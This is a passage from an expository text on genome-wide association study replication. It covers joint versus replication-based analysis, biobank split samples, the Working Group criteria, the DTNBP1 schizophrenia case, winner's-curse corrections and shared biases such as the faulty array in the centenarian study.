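A two-stage study also divides the participants, but its main purpose is to save money. When measuring hundreds of thousands of SNPs was expensive, researchers measured them all in only part of the sample, then measured the most promising ones in everyone else and analysed both stages together. Thomas and colleagues estimated that this typically costs about half as much as a single-stage study with similar power. In one optimized design with 500,000 SNPs, 30% of participants were in the first stage and about 1,850 SNPs went on to the second.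 This design cost 40% as much as a single-stage study, even though each measurement in the second stage cost about 17.5 times as much as one in the first. The cheapest designs needed considerably more participants, but slightly more expensive ones avoided most of that increase.

The last option is to measure every SNP in every participant and do a single analysis, with no replication sample. This gives the most power for a given number of people. The significance threshold still limits false positives due to chance, but there is no second dataset to reveal a flaw in the first.

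By 2009, falling prices had made this option popular. Thomas and colleagues report that most of the 13 centres in an American consortium on heart, lung and blood disorders were using it. One of them, a study of air pollution and children's health in Southern California, wanted to examine two outcomes and how genes interact with several exposures. Following up the best SNPs for every combination would have required a custom set of at least 12,000, costing nearly as much as measuring the full set again.

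### Why joint analysis beats testing the second stage alone

Researchers used to treat the second stage as a replication study, and counted an association only if it was significant in the second-stage data alone. In *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006), Andrew Skol and colleagues compared this practice with an analysis of both stages together. Their test uses the z-statistic from each stage, which is the difference between patients and controls divided by its standard error. A z-statistic further from zero means stronger evidence. If π is the share of participants in stage 1, the combined statistic is

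z_joint = √π · z₁ + √(1 − π) · z₂

The stage with more participants gets more weight. The square roots keep the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-statistic, so you can convert it into a p-value in the usual way.

In one example, a study has 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls and uses half of each group in stage 1 to test 300,000 markers. The most promising 10% of markers go on to stage 2. One marker has a real effect: each copy of its risk version multiplies the risk of disease by 1.40, and half of all copies in the population are the risk version. Testing the stage 2 data alone has 26% power to detect this marker, while analysing the data from both stages together has 74% power.

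Joint analysis needs a stricter threshold than a test of stage 2 alone. The stage 2 test has to correct for only 30,000 markers, so its threshold is 0.05 / 30,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (a z-statistic of 4.8). The joint statistic includes the data that researchers used to pick those markers, so it has to correct for all 300,000, which gives a threshold of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ (a z-statistic of 5.2).

But the joint statistic for the real marker is also much larger. If the disease affects one person in ten, the marker's z-statistic averages about 4.2 in each half of the sample, below the 4.8 needed. Combining the halves raises the average by 1.7, to 5.9, and the threshold by only 0.4, to 5.2.

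A test of the stage 2 data alone doesn't use most of the information from stage 1. A marker that only just made the top 10% in stage 1 counts the same as one that was close to genome-wide significance.

The table shows what happens in this example if researchers follow up fewer markers. The first row is Skol and colleagues' result, and the others come from the same method.

| Markers followed up | Power, stage 2 alone | Power, joint analysis |
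|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (10%) | 26% | 74% |
| 3,000 (1%) | 42% | 74% |
| 300 (0.1%) | 53% | about 70% |

Following up fewer markers helps the test of stage 2 alone, because it has to correct for fewer tests. It also makes stage 1 more likely to discard the real marker, which limits the power of both methods. Joint analysis has the higher power in every row.

Skol and colleagues found that joint analysis almost always had more power than analysing stage 2 alone, even when effect sizes differed between the stages. They recommended it for all two-stage GWAS, especially those with at least 30% of participants in stage 1 and at least 1% of markers followed up. When the first stage is very small, leaving out its data loses less information.

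However, these calculations assume that the data in both stages are sound. Suppose a laboratory error gives a marker with no effect a z-statistic of 8 in stage 1, and the marker has a z-statistic of 0 in stage 2. With an even split, the joint statistic is 8 × √0.5, or about 5.7, and the p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is genome-wide significant. A test of stage 2 alone would have rejected the marker. A joint analysis can only guard against this kind of error if researchers also report the result of each stage.

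### Whether joint analysis counts as replication

Skol and colleagues advise researchers to stop treating the second stage of such a study as a replication. Thomas and colleagues agree that joint analysis is the better test, but they say the study still needs an independent replication afterwards, because the second stage is only a cheaper way to make discoveries. They also cite the winner's curse, which affects any association that passes both stages. The replication should test the same SNPs with similar methods in new people from a similar population.

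Kraft and colleagues take a middle position, accepting a meta-analysis of several independent GWAS as replication if it was planned in advance and the combined evidence is strong and consistent. Because different teams study different populations, often with different technology, a mistake by one team is unlikely to appear in all the studies. The search can also include every participant.

The three diabetes studies illustrate how combining data increases power. For a variant with an odds ratio of 1.2, whose risk version makes up 40% of copies, the consortium's study had a 13% chance of reaching the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold. Adding the second study raised this to 55%, and adding the third raised it to 82%. If each study had needed to reach that threshold separately, they would almost certainly have missed the variant. For an odds ratio of 1.1, even the three studies combined had less than 2% power.

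Consistent evidence across studies is essential because one large study can make a meta-analysis significant by itself. Kraft and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an analysis that allows the effect to differ between studies. Such an analysis is less likely to produce a false positive from a single biased dataset, but it also has less power to detect real associations.

The disagreement is partly about what replication is for. Skol and colleagues asked how to separate real associations from chance with a fixed number of participants, and their answer holds up well. Thomas and colleagues also wanted protection against bias and an uninflated estimate of the effect. A meta-analysis of separate studies can provide much of that protection, but its estimate can still be inflated because it includes the data that led researchers to select the variant.

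### Two analyses of the same heartbeats

Biobanks made this choice harder, because a collection can be so large or unusual that no comparable one exists. Huffman gave an example from UK Biobank, where tens of thousands of participants pedalled a stationary bicycle while electrodes recorded their heartbeat. A slow rise in heart rate during exercise, or a slow recovery afterwards, is associated with a higher risk of death. No other study had both genetic data and exercise recordings on a similar scale. In 2018, two teams published GWAS of these recordings and handled the lack of a replication cohort differently.

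Verweij, van de Vegte and van der Harst (2018), in *Genetic study links components of the autonomous nervous system to heart-rate profile*, analysed all 58,818 eligible participants together. They used a stricter significance threshold of 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ instead of replication and found 25 signals in 23 regions of the genome.

*Thirty loci identified for heart rate response to exercise and recovery* (Ramírez, van Duijvenboden and colleagues, 2018) studied the rise in heart rate during exercise and the fall during the minute afterwards. The study randomly divided its participants into a discovery sample of about 40,000 and a replication sample of about 27,000. About 30 variants with p-values below 10⁻⁶ in the discovery sample were followed up, and 13 replicated. A combined analysis of all participants at the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ then gave 30 signals, including all 13 that had replicated.

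Ramírez and colleagues' results are the best measure of how many signals were lost by splitting the sample, because they used the same participants and methods in both analyses. Of the 17 additional signals in the full analysis, 14 had not been selected for follow-up in the split analysis and three had failed in the replication sample. The full analysis used a more lenient threshold, but that explains little of the difference. Under Verweij and colleagues' stricter threshold, it would still have found 25 of its 30 signals, nearly twice as many as the split analysis found.

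Some of the lost signals are almost certainly real. Two of them lie near the genes ACHE and CHRM2, which Huffman notes had already been linked to resting heart rate in an independent dataset. Nerves slow the heart by releasing acetylcholine. CHRM2 encodes the heart's main receptor for this chemical, and ACHE encodes the enzyme that breaks it down. The variant near CHRM2 had a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ in the discovery sample, so it narrowly missed the threshold.

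The list of replicated signals also depended on how the sample was randomly divided. For the rise in heart rate, variants near the genes RNF220 and PAX2 missed the threshold in the larger discovery sample but had p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the smaller replication sample.

The benefit of the split is harder to see, because there is no sign that it caught an error that the usual threshold would have let through. All nine signals that reached genome-wide significance in the discovery sample were also significant in the full analysis. Only one of them, a variant near MCTP2 associated with recovery after exercise, had failed to replicate. Its p-value in the replication sample was 0.02, and the same variant replicated for the rise in heart rate, so low power is a more likely explanation than a false positive. But an analysis of the full data would repeat any bias in them, and Ramírez and colleagues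 acknowledged that their 17 additional signals still needed replication in an independent dataset.

The two teams' results are harder to compare because their methods differed. Ramírez and colleagues adjusted for resting heart rate, while Verweij and colleagues measured recovery at five earlier time points and excluded participants at higher risk of heart disease. Still, Ramírez and colleagues found 16 of the other team's 23 regions. This suggests that most of the findings don't depend on the details of the analysis, but the agreement doesn't guard against chance findings because both teams used largely the same people.

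The replication sample was not fully independent. Huffman points out that a biobank collects, processes and checks all its data together before anyone divides them. If the recordings or DNA measurements had a flaw linked to a variant, both samples would contain it. A random split can also put relatives in different samples, so Ramírez and colleagues removed 818 people from the replication sample.

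Huffman concluded that strict replication may no longer always be necessary before publication for common variants in very large studies. Researchers should still seek it, Huffman wrote, but until then they could rely on other evidence, such as associations with related traits or signs that a variant affects the activity of a nearby gene. Insisting on replication would also make it harder to publish studies of people without European ancestry, for whom few other datasets exist. Huffman advised more caution for rare variants, to avoid a return to the false positives of the candidate-gene era.

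A large sample and a strict threshold leave few false positives from chance, so the case for common variants is strong in that respect. The proposed substitutes are weaker. The 18 candidate genes for depression were also biologically plausible, but they did no better than other genes when researchers tested them properly. Evidence about a gene's function can help explain an association, but researchers can find a plausible story for many genes, and often look for one only after seeing the result.

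### What studies did in 2025 and 2026

Most recent large studies pool all available data. For *Genetic analysis of circulating metabolic traits in 619,372 individuals*, Tambets, Jesse and colleagues (2026) examined 249 measures of fats, amino acids and other substances in the blood. They ran a GWAS in the Estonian Biobank and in each of six ancestry groups in UK Biobank, then combined the results in a meta-analysis. They held back no replication sample, and found 88,127 associations between a region of the genome and one of the measures.

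They did make two comparisons that bear on replication. Genetic effects in the Estonian participants and in the European-ancestry group from UK Biobank were very similar, with a median genetic correlation of 0.91. The new study also confirmed, on average, 93% of the associations from an earlier study of 136,016 people. But this second comparison mainly supports the earlier findings. It doesn't test the 7,790 independent variants that the earlier study had not reported, and finding such variants is the main reason for doing a larger study.

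Comparisons with earlier work can also overstate agreement if some of the same people took part in both studies. *Genetic architecture of plasma metabolome in 254,825 individuals* compared its estimated effects with those from 19 earlier studies. The median correlation was 0.99 for studies that included UK Biobank participants and 0.93 for those that did not. The lower figure, though still high, is the better guide to agreement with independent data.

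A meta-analysis can show how widely a finding holds by listing the results from each biobank. *Global multi-ancestry genome-wide analyses identify genes and biological pathways*, a study of thyroid disease, reports how many biobanks reached the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ at each location. A high number is informative, but a low one may only mean that most of the biobanks were too small. Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*, compared 679 traits in UK Biobank and the Finnish biobank FinnGen. They identified 37,148 variants that were genome-wide significant in one of the biobanks or in a meta-analysis of both, and the two biobanks shared only 9.5% of them. The other 90% cannot all be false associations. Biobanks differ in how many patients they have, how they define a disease and how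 common a variant is, and any of these differences can keep a real association from reaching the threshold.

Published results have made it much easier to use a separate cohort. Many biobanks post their results for every variant, so a team can look up its own findings without recruiting anyone. *A scalable variational inference approach for increased mixed-model association power* looked up its UK Biobank findings in results from FinnGen and Biobank Japan. *A genome-wide association study identifies EYA2 as a contributing gene* looked up a single variant associated with diabetic eye disease. The variant's p-value was 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ in UK Biobank, only just below the threshold, and between 0.003 and 0.015 in three of the four other datasets. In the fourth, the estimated effect was in the same direction but too uncertain to count for or against the association.

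Other studies combine several designs. *A genome-wide association study and genetic risk score* searched two Hong Kong cohorts for variants linked to the age at which Chinese people develop diabetes, then checked the best ones in a third cohort. It treated this check as supporting evidence, not confirmation, and pooled all three cohorts to get the most precise estimates. It also reported a single-stage analysis of the same data and tested the resulting variants in a separate cohort from Shanghai. This order follows Skol and colleagues' advice on how to make discoveries and Thomas and colleagues' advice on what to do after making them.

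Sometimes the only available replication cohort is too small to test each variant. *Sex-stratified genome-wide association meta-analysis of major depressive disorder* had a Scottish replication cohort that included 2,441 women and 938 men with depression. The study therefore tested whether its leading variants had effects in the same direction in the Scottish cohort more often than the 50% expected by chance. At least 12 of the 16 variants found in women would have to agree in direction for a p-value below 0.05. Such a result would support the list as a whole, but would not show which variants were truly associated with depression.

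The old disagreement over replication versus joint analysis still matters most in small studies. *Genetic Investigation of Corrected QT Interval Sensitivity to Oral Bepridil Hydrochloride Hydrate* looked for variants that affect how patients' heart rhythm responds to a drug, using a discovery sample of 443 people and a replication sample of 78. The best of the three variants it followed up had a p-value of 0.024 in the replication sample, which missed the corrected threshold of 0.017. When the two samples were combined, its p-value was 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is genome-wide significant.

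The failure deserves more weight here than it would in a large study. Each of the other two variants had effects in opposite directions in the two samples, so at least some of the discovery results were unreliable. If none of the three variants had an effect, there would be a 14% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05 in the replication sample. The study had only 521 people, and its low power also makes its combined p-value less convincing.

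Combined results are also easy to mistake for replication. *Large-scale genome-wide analyses with proteomics integration reveal novel loci and biological insights*, a study of frailty, checked 36 leading variants in UK Biobank. In the UK Biobank data alone, 14 of them (39%) had p-values below 0.05. The study then combined these data with the discovery sample and reported that 35 (97%) "replicated" at the same threshold.

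The second figure is nearly meaningless, because the test includes the discovery data. If a variant has a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in one sample and shows no effect in another of equal size, its combined p-value is still about 10⁻⁴. A joint analysis has to use the genome-wide significance threshold, and only six of the 36 variants passed it in the combined data.

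## Deciding whether a finding has replicated

Researchers with a second sample still have to decide what result would count as confirmation. GWAS papers have used several definitions, some so loose that a variant with no effect could easily meet them. A working group convened by two US research agencies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, published criteria for replication in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), and geneticists still refer to them.

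### A procedure for testing a finding again

The Working Group's main criteria can be read as a series of steps, and each one closes off a particular way of going wrong.

1. Recruit enough people to tell the claimed effect from no effect. Otherwise, nobody can conclude much from a failure.

2. Use independent data, to expose errors peculiar to the first study. Different teams working with different populations are best, according to Ioannidis, Boffetta and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of cumulative evidence on genetic associations*.

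3. Study the same trait, or a very similar one. Researchers who can switch between definitions of a disease will sooner or later find one that gives a significant result. A change of definition can also hide a real association. Kraft and colleagues note that American men with prostate cancer are more likely than European men to have an early-stage tumour, because blood tests for the disease are more common in the United States.

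4. Start with people of similar ancestry. A marker's linkage disequilibrium with the causal variant can be weaker in another population. Researchers should test other populations later. Success there adds confidence, but failure doesn't necessarily refute the original finding.

5. Test the same variant or a near-perfect proxy. Geneticists measure the correlation between two variants by r², which runs from 0 to 1, and the Working Group wanted a value close to 1. With an r² of 0.5, a study needs about twice as many people to detect the association through the proxy. Researchers may test other variants in the region too, but they should label these as new hypotheses.

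6. Require the same direction. If the A version raised the risk in the discovery sample, it has to raise the risk in the replication sample. A variant with no effect will point the right way half the time, so this rule removes half of the false replications at no cost. A real association can reverse if the marker's correlation with the causal variant differs between populations. Kraft and colleagues consider this unlikely among people of similar continental ancestry, and they expect anyone who claims it to demonstrate the difference.

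7. Begin with the original genetic model. An additive model assumes that each copy of the risk version adds to the risk, a dominant model that one copy has the full effect, and a recessive model that only two copies matter. A researcher who tries all three has three chances of a fluke. The problem is worse for models that combine dozens of variants. If researchers rebuild such a model on the second dataset, it may be significant because of different variants, so they should publish the final model in enough detail for others to test it unchanged.

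8. Report every variant tested at every stage, along with all known earlier attempts at replication. Without the total, readers can't tell how many successes to expect by chance.

The Working Group also wanted the combined p-value from both samples to be smaller than the discovery p-value, where possible. This requirement is fairly weak. Suppose a variant only just reached genome-wide significance in the discovery sample. In a replication sample of the same size, a p-value of about 0.024 is enough to lower the combined p-value. In one a tenth of the size, a p-value of 0.40 is enough if the effect is in the same direction as in the discovery sample.

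Another criterion is a strong rationale for choosing which variants to follow up, such as evidence about what they do. Huffman objects that functional information is missing or incomplete for many genes, so a lack of it is a poor reason to exclude a variant.

### How studies "confirmed" DTNBP1

Research on schizophrenia and the gene DTNBP1 shows why replication studies should test the same variant as the original. In 2002 researchers linked the gene to schizophrenia in Irish families. Several teams then reported confirming the link in other European samples, but each team had measured a different set of SNPs, so the results were hard to compare.

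Mutsuddi, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of high-resolution HapMap of DTNBP1 (Dysbindin)*, found a way to compare them. They measured every SNP that any of the studies had reported as associated in the HapMap reference samples from people of European descent. This let them place each study's result on the same map of haplotypes, which are combinations of neighbouring SNP versions that people inherit together. None of the five "replications" had implicated the same haplotype as the original study.

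Differences between populations were an unlikely explanation, because Mutsuddi and colleagues found similar haplotypes at similar frequencies in all six studies. Several variants in the gene may still affect the risk. Chanock, Jaquish and colleagues called this a "strong possibility" in *Replication*, a presentation of the Working Group's ideas. The published article described it only as plausible, and as difficult to conclude from studies that had not tested the same markers.

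Chance can easily produce such a pattern. *Association study of the dystrobrevin-binding gene with schizophrenia* estimated that researchers would need more than 40 SNPs to cover the variation in and around DTNBP1. With 40 independent tests, a gene with no effect has an 87% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The real tests are partly correlated, which lowers this figure, but it would still be far above 5%. If a association with any variant in the gene counts as replication, most attempts could succeed without any real association.

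Some studies openly reported results that did not match the original finding. *Identifying potential risk haplotypes for schizophrenia at DTNBP1* (2005) found that none of the previously reported haplotypes were associated with schizophrenia. Two other haplotypes were associated in its Chinese sample, but none were in its Scottish samples. The paper advised caution but concluded that the results supported the gene, "albeit with haplotypes different from those of the original study". By the Working Group's criteria, the original finding had failed to replicate and the new association was a new hypothesis.

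Studies that tested the reported variants themselves did worse. *Failure to confirm allelic and haplotypic association* tested the SNPs from the original study and from later positive studies in 450 British patients and 450 controls, and found no association. That small sample would have had only about 54% power to detect the odds ratio of 1.26 in this report's first example.

In 2008, *No Significant Association of 14 Candidate Genes With Schizophrenia* reported a much larger test, which compared 1,870 patients with 2,002 controls and included DTNBP1 among its genes. It tested 69 SNPs that earlier studies had linked to schizophrenia. Four had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce three or four. The direction of an association also matters. Two SNPs in another gene, HTR2A, had p-values of about 0.03 to 0.04, but the version more common in patients was the opposite of the one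 reported before.

*A Genome-Wide Investigation of SNPs and CNVs in Schizophrenia* shows how to recheck a gene properly. For each of 25 candidate genes, it first tested the SNP that earlier studies had reported, or a proxy for it. It then tested other SNPs in the gene and corrected for their number. In the gene NOS1AP, the smallest of 45 p-values was 0.033, which might have passed for a confirmation, but the correction raised it to 1.

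Papers continued to support the DTNBP1 hypothesis after these results. *Association of DTNBP1 With Schizophrenia*, a later study of Han Chinese patients, has an affirmative title, although its best single SNP had a p-value of 0.03 and was not significant after correction. *Developmental Genes and Regulatory Proteins, Domains of Cognitive Impairment in Schizophrenia* concedes that the gene has not been prominent in GWAS, but argues that GWAS concentrate on diagnosis and symptoms and so neglect genes that affect cognition. That may be true, but cognition is a different trait, so the claim needs its own discovery and replication. Meanwhile, the most recent GWAS of schizophrenia described in *Mapping the cellular etiology of schizophrenia and complex brain phenotypes* found 287 regions in 320,404 people.

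### Setting the replication threshold

A replication doesn't have to meet the genome-wide threshold, because it tests far fewer variants, all of which have already passed one test. Ioannidis and colleagues accept a p-value below 0.05 if the replication excludes the discovery data and tests one specified variant with one specified model. When more variants are carried forward, the usual threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of variants.

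Suppose a GWAS makes a million independent tests and ten of the variants are real, as the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed. If its researchers carry forward every variant with a p-value below 10⁻⁴, and have 50% power at that threshold, they will have about five real variants and 100 false ones. In a replication with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, four of the real variants will pass, but so will about five of the false ones. Requiring the effect to have the same direction in both studies still leaves two or three false ones, which is too many. Dividing 0.05 by the 105 variants carried forward gives a threshold of about 0.0005, which reduces the expected number of false replications to 0.05.

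A more lenient discovery stage therefore needs a stricter replication, which needs more people. The table shows how the sample must grow to keep 80% power for a given effect size.

| Variants carried forward | Replication threshold | Relative sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 2.4 |
| 28,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 |

The last row corresponds to an actual plan, which Chanock and colleagues describe for prostate and breast cancer. The first study had only 1,150 patients and 1,150 controls. To avoid losing real variants at that stage, the plan was to test more than 28,000 of the 540,000 SNPs in a second sample of 4,600 patients and 4,600 controls, and then at least 1,500 in a third.

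Carrying forward fewer variants makes each one easier to replicate, but only if researchers choose them before looking at the replication data. If they test 100 variants, report the best five and divide the significance threshold by five instead of 100, the resulting threshold is 20 times too lenient. This is why the Working Group wanted results for every variant at each stage.

### The winner's curse in numbers

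The sample size also depends on the effect size, and the discovery study is the obvious source for an estimate of it. That estimate is too high on average because of the winner's curse, by an amount that follows from the z-statistic.

Take a real variant whose z-statistic would average 4 if researchers repeated the study many times. Chance spreads the individual results around 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Genome-wide significance requires a z-statistic of 5.45, so the variant passes only if chance adds at least 1.45, which happens about 7% of the time. The average among the studies in which it passes is

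average z = μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

where μ is the true average, c is the threshold, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With these numbers, the average is 4 + 0.139 / 0.0735, or about 5.9. The published effect will be nearly 50% too large.

Suppose a second team plans a replication with 80% power at a p-value below 0.05, which requires an average z-statistic of 2.8. The average z-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so a team that assumes the 5.9 is accurate will recruit (2.8 / 5.9)², or 23%, as many people as the discovery study. But the true average z-statistic in a sample of that size is 4 × √0.23, or about 1.9. This is just below the 1.96 needed for significance, so the true power is about 48%. To get 80% power, the team would need 49% as many people as the discovery study,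 more than twice what it recruited.

The problem nearly disappears when the original study had high power. For a variant with a true average of 7, the average after selection is about 7.1. *The projack* illustrates both cases with a GWAS of the skin disease psoriasis. The study followed up ten of its top SNPs in a larger sample of 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. All ten odds ratios moved closer to 1, but the strongest association, with an initial odds ratio of 2.78, moved comparatively little.

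This complicates the Working Group's request for an effect of similar magnitude. We should expect a real association to show a somewhat smaller effect in the replication, so a smaller effect is not by itself a reason for doubt.

### Correcting the estimate

The replication sample will give an uninflated estimate, but researchers planning the replication need a way to adjust the discovery estimate.

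Conditional likelihood methods run the formula above in reverse. They find the true effect that best explains the observed estimate, given that the estimate passed the threshold. An observed z-statistic of 7 becomes about 6.8, but the correction grows sharply near the threshold, where 5.9 becomes about 4 and 5.6 becomes about 0.5. A difference of 0.3 between two observed z-statistics, which could easily be luck, can therefore determine whether an effect looks substantial or almost absent.

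Other methods use the results for all variants, including those that did not pass. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the distribution of z-statistics across the genome and use it to set how much to shrink each one. A bootstrap method treats each variant's estimate as the true value, draws a new random estimate around it and ranks the variants again. The new estimates for the top-ranked variants are, on average, higher than the estimates they were drawn from, and this excess indicates how inflated the original top results are.

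Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, compared these methods on simulated data and on UK Biobank data for height, body mass index and type 2 diabetes. For the UK Biobank data, they split the participants in half and checked the corrected estimates from one half against the estimates from the other. Conditional likelihood tended to perform poorly, especially in large simulated studies, while the other methods gave similar results. All the corrections made much less difference in simulated studies of 300,000 people than in those of 30,000, because the larger studies had less bias to correct.

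### Comparing observed with expected replications

Researchers can also use corrected estimates to judge a whole set of replications at once. Adding up the power to replicate each variant gives the expected number of replications. If researchers follow up ten real variants with 48% power each, about five should replicate. Five failures would not be concerning, but ten would be, because all ten would fail less than 0.2% of the time.

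*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) made this comparison for GWAS of traits measured on a scale, such as height. Palmer and Pe'er collected 332 papers that had attempted a replication, but only 100 gave enough information to include. In these, 793 of 1,652 independent associations (48%) had a p-value below 0.05 in the replication sample, compared with the 1,498 expected from the published discovery effects. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the expected number to 888, which removed most of the shortfall.

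They traced the rest to two problems. In 13 papers, the discovery and replication samples came from different continental ancestries. Another 48 papers gave only the maximum size of the replication sample, but many participants lacked data for some variants, so those variants had less power than the papers implied. The remaining 39 papers, which had neither problem, covered 707 associations. The corrected prediction was that 458 would replicate, and 457 did. With thresholds divided by the number of variants in each paper, the prediction was 316, and 304 replicated.

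This is good evidence that GWAS replications in these papers worked about as well as their sample sizes allowed, but it doesn't show that all 707 associations were real. The correction was a form of conditional likelihood, which shrinks the estimated effects of borderline findings to almost nothing, and a tiny real effect has nearly the same predicted chance of replicating as a false positive. The 39 papers were only 12% of the original 332, and papers that report their methods well may be better in other ways. Palmer and Pe'er had to assume that the papers listed every variant they followed up, and they examined only replications reported in the original papers.

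They also found a sign of selective publication. Papers in higher-impact journals, most notably *Nature Genetics*, tended to report more replications than expected from their statistical power, while papers in lower-impact journals tended to report fewer.

### Reading a failed replication

How much a failure should lower confidence depends on its power. The odds that an association is real change as follows:

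odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − threshold)

Suppose the odds that a finding is true are 10 to 1 in favour after the discovery study. If a replication with 48% power then fails at a threshold of 0.05, the odds are still about 5.5 to 1 in favour. If a replication with 95% power fails instead, the odds become about 2 to 1 against.

In the prostate cancer data that Chanock and colleagues presented, the SNP rs6983267 had a p-value of 0.12 in the smallest of five studies, which had 459 patients and 455 controls. This failure was harmless because the risk version made up 56% of copies in patients and 51% in controls, a gap close to those in the four larger studies, which all had p-values of 0.01 or less. The p-value for all five studies together was 9.4 × 10⁻¹³. Anyone who looked only at whether each study was significant would have counted the smallest one as a contradiction.

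Researchers therefore need to look at the estimated effect and its uncertainty, and to calculate power from a corrected estimate. *Genome-Wide Association Study in Two Cohorts*, a study of mice, found that none of its associations with physical activity replicated, even at a significance threshold of 0.05, although it had calculated a power of almost 100%. That calculation ignored the winner's curse and differences between the two groups of mice, so the study then modeled both.

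When a replication with adequate power fails, Kraft and colleagues treat a false positive in the original study as the default explanation, particularly if the first result barely reached significance. Researchers can check other explanations. If they blame a difference in linkage disequilibrium, they should use reference data to show that the correlations differ enough between the two populations to hide the association. If they blame measurement or study design, they should estimate how much it would change the result, as the diabetes researchers could do for FTO, where one study had matched patients and controls on body mass index. A real effect may also exist only in some people, such as those with a family history or a rare exposure. Kraft and colleagues note that such interactions have been very hard to establish, and that explanations devised after the failure need testing in new data.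 Researchers mostly skipped that step with the successive versions of the serotonin transporter hypothesis.

The Working Group counted a negative result against the original finding only if it met the same criteria as a positive one. The study also had to examine the same trait in a population with comparable ancestry and have enough power to detect an effect of the appropriate size. The group wanted journals to publish such results, ideally within three to nine months of the original report.

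The 2008 study of 14 schizophrenia genes comes close to this standard. It tested the reported SNPs in people of European ancestry, the group that had provided most of the earlier support, and stated its power. It could reliably detect most common variants that raised risk by at least 25% to 50%, depending on the gene, if a tested SNP was a good proxy for the variant. The study acknowledged that it could not rule out smaller effects. A negative result like this refutes the effect that earlier studies claimed but can't show that a gene has no effect.

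### Grading the accumulated evidence

After several studies, a verdict of replicated or not replicated is often too crude. A panel that met in Venice in November 2006 devised a grading system, which Ioannidis and colleagues published. It gives each association three letter grades, one each for the amount of evidence, the consistency of replication and the protection from bias.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
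| Amount | Over 1,000 people in the smallest genetic group | 100 to 1,000 | Under 100 |
| Replication | Sound meta-analysis, little inconsistency | Some flaws in methods, or moderate inconsistency | No replication, failed replication or large inconsistency |
| Protection from bias | Bias could change the size of the effect but probably not create it | No obvious bias, but important information missing | Bias could account for the association |

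Three As make the evidence strong, any C makes it weak, and everything else is moderate. The panel measured inconsistency by I², the share of the variation between studies' results beyond what chance would produce. It called an I² of 25% to 50% moderate and anything higher large. The smallest genetic group is the rarest group the study compares. If disease risk depends on having two copies of a version, and 3% of people have two, an A for amount requires more than 30,000 participants.

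The panel acknowledged that the cut-offs are arbitrary, and evidence graded A for amount can still have little power to detect a weak association. With 1,000 people in the smallest group, the power to detect an odds ratio of 1.1 at the 0.05 level is only 18% to 32%. Many associations that GWAS have found since then are weaker than an odds ratio of 1.1.

Most of the panel also thought that, for common variants, biological evidence was unlikely to make an association highly credible if the statistical evidence had not already done so.

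Grades apply to an association in a particular population, and they can change. A variant in the gene CFH received three As for macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, in people of European descent. A meta-analysis of 11 studies with 8,991 people found that one copy of the risk version multiplied the odds of disease by about 2.5 and two copies by about six. In Asian populations, the evidence was weak because only about 3% of copies of the gene were the risk version, and the scattered studies were too small to detect even an effect that large.

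Replication within the original GWAS paper did not settle whether a variant near the gene INSIG2 is associated with obesity. The paper tested the variant in four more populations and found the association in three of them. These follow-up samples included 9,881 people, and the panel graded the evidence ABA, or moderate. Within months, three other teams tested the variant in more than 21,000 people from seven populations and found no association, which reduced the grade to ACA, or weak.

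## Errors that replication does not catch

A second sample protects against chance findings, but not against an error that affects both samples in the same way. Kraft and colleagues warned that a false association may replicate consistently if many studies share the bias behind it. Several later cases show how this happens.

### Why a bias replicates

An estimated effect is the sum of the real effect, any bias in the study, and noise from the luck of who happens to be in the sample. If the discovery and replication samples have the same bias, then

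estimate 1 = effect + bias + noise 1

estimate 2 = effect + bias + noise 2

When both samples share the same bias, only the noise is independent between them. Even if the real effect is zero, both estimates will centre on the bias and agree as well as they would for a real effect of that size.

Larger samples make false associations from biased data more likely, because they reduce noise but not bias. Suppose one version of a variant makes up 20% of copies in both patients and controls, but a flaw in the data makes it look like 21% in patients. With 5,000 people in each group, a study has about a 42% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. With 100,000 in each group, it has a 99% chance of reaching genome-wide significance, and so does a replication of the same size with the same flaw.

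If the two samples have different biases, their estimates will differ by more than noise would explain, and a large enough replication can reveal the problem. Researchers therefore need a second sample or method that is unlikely to have the same flaw, and so does an AI system that tests its own hypotheses.

### A faulty array in the longevity study

In July 2010, Paola Sebastiani, Thomas Perls and colleagues at Boston University reported in *Science* that 150 SNPs could distinguish centenarians from other people with 77% accuracy. They had compared 801 very old people, most of them over 100, with 926 controls and found 70 genome-wide significant SNPs. The study also included a replication, in which they tested the 70 SNPs in 254 other very old people, whom a company had recruited separately, and 341 more controls. Thirty-three replicated.

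Critics objected within two weeks. The team had used several types of array, chips that each read hundreds of thousands of SNPs at once. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the team used an array with 370,000 variants for most of the centenarians and one with 610,000 for about 10% of them. Science Insider reported that critics were concerned the 610,000-variant array might misread some SNPs, and that the team had used it more often for centenarians than for controls.

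A fault that affects a tenth of the centenarians' samples can produce a very strong association. Suppose the array wrongly reads everyone as having two copies of a version that makes up 10% of copies. If a tenth of the centenarians and none of the controls are measured on it, the version will seem to make up 19% of copies in centenarians and 10% in controls. In a study of this size, the p-value would be far below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

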